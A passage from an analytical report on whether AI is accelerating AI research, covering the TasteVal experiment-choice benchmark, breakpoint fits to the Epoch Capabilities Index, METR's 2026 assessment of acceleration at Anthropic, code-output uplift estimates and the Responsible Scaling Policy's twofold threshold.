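One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The two contributors interviewed had each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records. But a full training run in the contest takes less than two minutes on eight chips, while testing some ideas for training the largest models may require millions of dollars of compute.

### Measuring how well AI chooses experiments

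AI could ease a compute bottleneck by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts became the baseline.

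The main result is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 chip-hours to match a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores, by contrast, doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no significant acceleration. The two results are compatible because an expert's score may rise only slightly during the last 20 hours of an attempt, so a slightly better model can match the final score in half the time. The multiplier is the more relevant measure if compute is the bottleneck, but its fast growth may not mean that models are finding much better solutions.

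Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether AI labour can replace compute. They made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its compute efficiency 1.38-fold and its total cost by 53%. This is weak evidence for substitution, because the 95% interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

The tasks are easier than research at an AI company in several ways. Each has a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers roughly halved. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a fundamentally new idea. The tasks also don't require choosing which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research, and found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time,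 compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people.

If the measured trend applied to research at AI companies, the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters would give an 88% chance, up from 51%, that better research judgement alone makes progress accelerate. Its median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations.

They also used the result in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, so each point makes experiments about 15.1% more productive. The threshold is 15.4%, so better experiments alone would fall just short even if they took the whole research budget. But each point also improves AI researchers, which is equivalent to running 15–30% more copies of them. If AI did all the research and spending were split evenly between experiments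 and AI researchers, the combined gain would pass the threshold if each point was worth more than about 16% more copies.

This result depends on full automation. If a third of spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the 15–30% range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points for the multiplier to double. With full automation and evenly split spending, the whole 15–30% range would be above the threshold at one end of that interval. At the other end, an ECI point would have to be worth at least 23% more copies to reach the threshold.

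## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the search for a change in slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure capability, combines many benchmarks because each covers only a narrow range of ability. The best models have gained points faster since 2024, but the size of the speed-up depends on which models are included in the trend and on how the index converts test scores into points.

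### Why scores flatten

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it has to stop rising even if models keep improving. Suppose capability grows at a constant rate and a benchmark's score follows an S-curve. In four successive years the best score might be 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The last gain is only 10 points, after two of 38, so progress appears to be stalling. At the bottom of the same curve, scores of 0.2%, 2% and 12% misleadingly look like a sudden take-off.

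If the S-curve is logistic, converting scores to log odds removes the flattening. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists scores that the companies reported. GPT-5.2 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (54.2% against 37.6%), but by only 6 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (93.2% against 87%). In log odds, the gaps are 0.68 and 0.72. The 6-point gap near the top of the scale may therefore reflect as large a difference in ability as the 17-point gap near the middle.

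The true ceiling may also be below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty questions. A model's score, and therefore its apparent distance from the ceiling, also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a proprietary adapter but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Putting models on one scale

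In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues link scores to capability with the equation

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A steep slope means the questions are similarly hard, so scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability.

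The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on only about seven of these tests, but models with no tests in common can still be connected through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. In the made-up example below, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
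|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 73% | 5 |

With a slope of 1, the log odds of a score equal *C* − *D*. From the easy test scores, the old model's capability is therefore 0 and the middle model's is 2. The middle model scored 12% on the hard test, so its capability is 2 units below that test's difficulty, which is 4. The new model scored 73% on the same test, so its capability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5. The equation also predicts that the new model would score 99% on the easy test and the old model 2% on the hard one.

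These results depend on the hard test's slope. If the slope is 2, the same scores imply a difficulty of 3 for the hard test and a capability of 3.5 for the new model, which halves its lead over the middle model. Scores from a second model that took both tests can determine the slope. A model that gets 95% on the easy test has a capability of 3, so it should get 27% on the hard test if the slope is 1 and 50% if the slope is 2. A fit that underestimates the slopes of newer benchmarks will exaggerate recent progress.

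The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, because predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of the paper's units equal to about 24 points on the index.

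### The forecast to 2028

The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. Ho and colleagues extended this trend for three years, from GPT-5's 2.65 units to roughly 4.4 in October 2028. They call the forecast naive because it leaves out anything that might change the growth rate, such as a compute slowdown or AI's contribution to research.

To make the units easier to interpret, they also fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. It explained 85% of the variation:

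*h* = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

with *h* in minutes. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the trend implies a doubling about every four months. The paper's forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. The formula gives this figure only if a week has 168 hours, so the forecast is equivalent to about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Starting from GPT-5, it implies a horizon of about 27 hours for a model released in early September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. METR put Astra's horizon at about a working week, near the top of the range implied by the growth rate's interval.

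The choice of data matters more. Dropping random subsets of benchmarks hardly changed the median growth rate, but adding the sparse scores from before 2023 lowered growth to 0.42 units a year and the 2028 forecast to about 3.8 units.

### Looking for a bend

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could be used to detect an acceleration soon after it began. They simulated models whose capabilities suddenly started growing faster, generated benchmark scores from them, and fitted two straight segments to the estimated capabilities. At moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

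On real data, the same method placed a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below the paper's threshold of two for raising an alarm.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the fit on 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Two segments scored better than one on the Bayesian information criterion in about 80% of resamples of the models. However, Epoch AI compared the two-segment fit only with a single straight line, so the analysis could not distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

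In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In the formulas below, *t* is time.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
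| Piecewise line | One line, or two if the data justify a break |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) |

The analysts refitted the curves each time they added a result, and ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. They prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

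On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Its second line starts with the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, so it has no break date to estimate. This choice relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known to start a new line that autumn.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no external tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such limits, which may be why reasoning models did not speed up progress on WeirdML. It was also the one measure with little data from before reasoning models.

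### How much depends on GPT-4

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its separate ECI trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Frontier reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was already almost five points higher in September 2024.

That jump may explain why the earlier fits put the break in April. They require the two segments to meet, so they can't represent a jump. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. A fit with joined segments could therefore put the bend in spring 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

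But progress may also have sped up before reasoning models arrived. The slope of 6 points a year comes from ten models, and the earliest, GPT-4 from March 2023, strongly affects it. GPT-4 was an outlier at launch. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that the leader has since changed 17 times, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

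Fitting only the nine models other than GPT-4 raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and lowers the acceleration ratio from 2.2 to 1.3, although the jump is still about five points. It isn't clear that GPT-4 should be excluded, because the best available score did stay almost flat for a year. But since one model changes the ratio this much, the evidence for a jump is stronger than the evidence that the growth rate doubled.

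### What 2026 showed

If the faster trend is lasting, the leading models should have kept gaining 13 or 14 points a year in 2026. If reasoning training gave a one-off gain, growth should have fallen back once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly.

The table compares three growth rates for 2026. A line through the record-setting reasoning models up to December 2025 rises 13.1 points a year and reaches 154 that month, so all three projections start at 154.

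| Growth from December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 157 | 159 | 160 |
| 10.8 points a year (the same, without GPT-4) | 160 | 162 | 164 |
| 13.1 points a year (reasoning models) | 161 | 164 | 166 |
| Measured | 162 (Claude Fable 5) | 166–169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Growth clearly did not return to 6.4 points a year at the start of 2026. The other two rates were hard to tell apart in June, when their projected scores differed by about one point and the 90% interval for a leading model's score was about three points either way. By November the measured score was well above both projections. The gain could still be a one-off that lasted longer than expected, in which case the slowdown would come later.

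The November result might be the start of another acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and note that it is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but is only one data point. The September trend gives 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so the score is at the top of the interval. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose at about 27 points a year. An error of three points in either score would change that rate by seven points a year. Epoch also switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the index in the meantime, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

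A similar question came up in the spring, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for its strong results: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible and suggested checking whether the next one or two major releases were also above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 beat the 13.1-point line by about three and two points respectively, but these margins are within the uncertainty of their scores, so the check did not settle the question. The same question now applies to Fable 5.2. Todd also notes that Anthropic's own version of the index can give different results.

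### Benchmarks that suit the models

The change in slope could also come from the choice of tests. Benchmark designers try to distinguish between the leading models of the day, and since 2024 they have produced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. If newer tests increasingly measure what newer models do best, the index can rise faster without a matching gain in other abilities.

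The fitted slopes are consistent with this. On average, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so the index changes from one kind of test to another at about the same time as the trend bends. METR's task set has a similar transition from very short tasks to longer ones. The ECI and time horizons may therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a transition, shows no acceleration.

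Ho and colleagues tested for a narrower problem, whether companies were tuning models to the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that AI companies had publicised and from those they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about three ECI points) higher on the publicised benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against heavy tuning, but unpublicised benchmarks can still favour reasoning models.

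The mix of tests can also change which model leads. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 on software engineering. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

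If the change of tests caused the whole speed-up, the slope should change much less on a fixed set of tests. The fast growth of late 2026 is harder to explain this way. The newer benchmarks had been in use for some time by then, so the mix of tests would have had to change again.

### Whether the bend depends on the units

Even with a perfect choice of tests, the size of an ECI point depends on the assumed S-curve. On the logistic curve, raising a benchmark score from 88% to 95% takes 3.4 times as much capability as raising it from 50% to 57%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which both gains take the same amount. The two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the data don't show which spacing is right.

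Some findings would still hold if the index used a different scale. Suppose the new scale is a smooth, increasing function *f* of the old one. The growth rate on the new scale is *f*′(*C*) times the old rate. At a sharp break in slope, *C* is the same just before and just after, so *f*′(*C*) cancels and the ratio of the two slopes doesn't change. A jump in *C* also appears on the new scale, although its size may change.

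Gradual acceleration, however, can disappear when the scale is changed. Capability that grows as the square of time on one scale grows linearly on the square root of that scale. The published ratio is also an average over several years, during which the best score rose from about 109 to 154 points. If a point above 127, roughly the level at the April 2024 break, represented only 54% as much improvement as a point below it, then 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it would be the same rate of progress. It would be a strange coincidence for the scale to change so abruptly at that level, unless the switch to newer benchmarks caused it. A more gradual change in how much improvement a point represents could still account for part of the speed-up, particularly if the speed-up was gradual too.

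## METR's 2026 estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Epoch AI's index covers models that outsiders can test, but AI companies also have newer, unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to scores for its unreleased models and to other internal data, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version of the findings, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the change. The estimate is close to a slope METR fitted to benchmark scores, but the guess about the cause depends much more on judgement.

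### Access and redactions

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR's list of the data it received, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys on AI use, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

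METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially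 sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

Full access did not settle the question either. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders can read METR's opinion of this evidence but can't repeat most of the analysis.

### The acceleration ratio

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online methods notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch's public data. Few results connect the internal and public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic looks for a change of pace by calculating the acceleration ratio from a breakpoint fit.

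METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest of these is well outside the interval, which accounts for noise within one analysis but not for the choice of analysis. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

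When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to ability and the lower ratio a poor guide to the pace at Anthropic. The first explanation would considerably weaken the main result, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

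The ratio would also overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and METR lists reasons why it may have been. If a typical rate would have been 15% higher, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.65. AECI also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which may overstate broader progress, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top of many of its benchmarks. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

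### A steeper slope or a single jump

The Indian Express lists three unreleased models among Anthropic's strongest of 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7× in its technical documentation for the released model Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

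The added models also help distinguish a lasting change in slope from a single jump. Anthropic's trend line through Claude Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, but Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 above it. One unusually good model could explain this pattern even if the underlying rate had not changed. The table compares such a jump with growth that became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025.

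| Date | Points above the old trend: one jump in April 2026 | Points above the old trend: 1.9× slope since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

In April the two cases differed by 0.3 points, far less than the error in a model's score. By October they were more than six points apart, but only someone with access to the latest unreleased models could see the difference.

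A one-time jump also makes a fitted line steeper. Suppose Anthropic's models were evenly spaced over the year, and the later segment had to start on the old trend in October 2025. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through the year would give a ratio of about 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval. After a second year of growth at the old rate, the ratio would fall to 1.3.

thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still believe in a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule it out. They do make it much less likely, because a ratio of 1.9 requires further gains after the jump. However, a few models from the last months of the period have a large effect on the slope. If the next generation or two fell back towards the old rate, the change would look like two or three jumps close together.

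A forecast depends more on whether the pace will rise again than on whether the change lasts. Suppose the whole change came from feedback, and growth follows a law with a constant feedback exponent. AECI points are roughly proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, so the ratio *r* is enough to estimate when the law diverges. The middles of the two periods are about 16 months apart. The old slope applies for the first 9.5 of those months and the new slope for the last six. The law then diverges roughly (0.79 + 0.5*r*)/(*r* ln *r*) years after April 2026.

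| Ratio | Where it comes from | Date of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 2039 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | Mid-2029 |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the 95% interval | Autumn 2028 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | September 2027 |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the 95% interval | January 2027 |

METR did not publish these dates, and they are not predictions, because a single change of slope could come from either feedback or a one-off rise in the growth rate.

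### How much of the change is due to AI

The ratio measures how much faster scores rose, whatever the cause. The simplest rival explanation is that Anthropic began to scale up its training runs more quickly. Compute that grows at a constant rate adds the same number of points every year, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth sped up. METR had the company's figures for training compute and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

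Compute growth would also have had to increase so much that METR would easily have noticed. Cunningham and colleagues associated each *e*-fold increase in compute with about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. If AECI points are similar in size, an extra 12.2 points a year would require yearly compute growth to rise 6.5-fold, for example from 4× to 26×.

Human researchers could also have sped up progress. A forum user, andsoitis, posted a passage that appears to be from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. It attributes the model's gains to specific human research advances made without meaningful help from the AI models available at the time. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It believes AI's share has grown since then and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026.

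METR reached the 80% figure by judgement rather than calculation. It had excluded compute, and its interviews and the staff surveys were consistent with AI use doubling the pace of progress. Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. METR calls its judgement substantially uncertain, and most of the evidence behind it is private.

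AI's share of the acceleration also depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, Anthropic would otherwise have progressed at 1.18 times its old rate, and AI multiplied its pace by about 1.6. But research usually gets harder, and METR had expected diminishing returns to make any marked acceleration unlikely. If progress without AI would have slowed to 0.9 times the old rate, AI more than doubled the pace, and its share of the acceleration was over 100%.

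METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration, and found no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments within the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What employees report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

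According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company. The answers also depend on the question. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3× in speed but only 1.4–2× in the value of work. AI makes many small tasks much faster, but some of them were hardly worth doing before.

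People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's employees have better tools and more practice, so they have probably gained something, but the trial is a good reason not to treat a poll of them as a measurement of how much.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier report of a fourfold gain would imply if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as a workforce that had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers this very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain would be even less likely.

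### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is easier to count. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa worked out what the figure might imply for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. He started from a standard formula in economics:

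*Y* = *q*₁^β · *q*₂^(1−β)

*Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *q*₁ is the amount of code, *q*₂ is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times as much code raises *Y* by a factor of 8^β, so the uplift is 2.8× when β is one half.

One objection is that extra code is of little use without more ideas and analysis. Kwa replies that, in that case, researchers would have spent less of their time coding. For code output to still rise eightfold, AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive, which leaves much more time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers should instead spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the same output. The table shows the result for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and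 other work.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

Uplift barely changes with σ, partly because the effect of σ almost cancels out when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to the eightfold rise used in the estimate. Uplift is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa set β at half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. Uplift would be only 1.9× if β were 30%, and 4.3× if it were 70%.

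The new code may also be worth less per line. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing eightfold output by 1.83 gives about 4.4-fold. With that lower figure, uplift is between 1.8× and 2.1× in a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than routine code. But the trial's estimate is imprecise and comes from older models. Code output at Anthropic also rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so a wordier style probably explains little of the increase.

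Some of the extra code may contribute almost nothing to research. Kwa gives examples from METR that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because working with AI is fun. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for these problems, is about 2.5×. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

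Research also needs compute, so it speeds up by less than the uplift to researchers. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table applies this rule to each piece of evidence, with compute held constant.

| Evidence | Researcher uplift | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| Code output, adjusted for longer code | 1.8–2.1× | 1.4–1.5× |
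| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4× | 2.1× |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12× | 3.9× |

Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, before the newest internal models. It is close to the factor of 1.6 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution in October, but the exponents and β are so uncertain that the agreement is weak evidence. The Slack polls imply about twice the speed-up measured on AECI. Either employees greatly overestimate their gains, or the extra work produces diminishing returns.

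### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasters expected less acceleration than METR estimated. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15–1.3× in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, although its lowest plausible value, 1.3×, equals the top of that range.

Anthropic also raised its estimates during the year. In April it said the acceleration from AI was well below 2×. In late September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5× or more. Kwa wrote around the middle of the year that overall research speed could double within the next year or so. That forecast now looks reasonable, and perhaps too cautious.

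thezvi considers the November estimate several months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the AI Futures Project had itself put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That estimate covered many predictions, so AI's effect on research could be ahead of schedule while other predictions are late. Todd, who had treated Mythos Preview as possibly a chance result in the spring, later extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

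### The twofold threshold

The acceleration ratio matters for Anthropic's safety rules as well as for forecasts. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company watches for a "dramatic acceleration", meaning a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress caused by AI. The threshold is an early warning, because AI that speeds up its own development could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

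METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about this risk in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence outside the report.

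By August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's next risk report, which said Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the confidential data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97×, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

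METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, the author of Bio Anchors, now at METR, went further and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold.

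None of the published measurements is precise enough to show whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. If we read the interval around 1.9 as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. The policy also counts only the acceleration caused by AI. If non-AI causes account for a fifth of the acceleration, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before AI had doubled the pace. If progress would have slowed without AI, a total below twice the old rate could be enough. Two companies with the same data could therefore disagree about whether they are just below or just above the threshold.

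Kwa raises a separate problem with the threshold: it counts only AI's contribution to research speed and leaves out the effect of growing compute. Under the rule he borrows from Greenblatt, researcher uplift would have to reach about 3.5× before AI doubled the speed of research. If compute also grew eightfold over two years, research would be moving 5.1 times as fast by the time the threshold was reached.

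McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would, in the coming weeks, publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

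## OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss curves

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their successive models' pretraining losses, which AI companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting unseen text, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. To convert that decline into a growth rate for effective compute, a forecaster has to guess the lowest loss any model could reach. Inferring capability from loss is harder, because models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

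### OpenAI's figures and METR's fit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss series on 22 November. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test data are a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out from training. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

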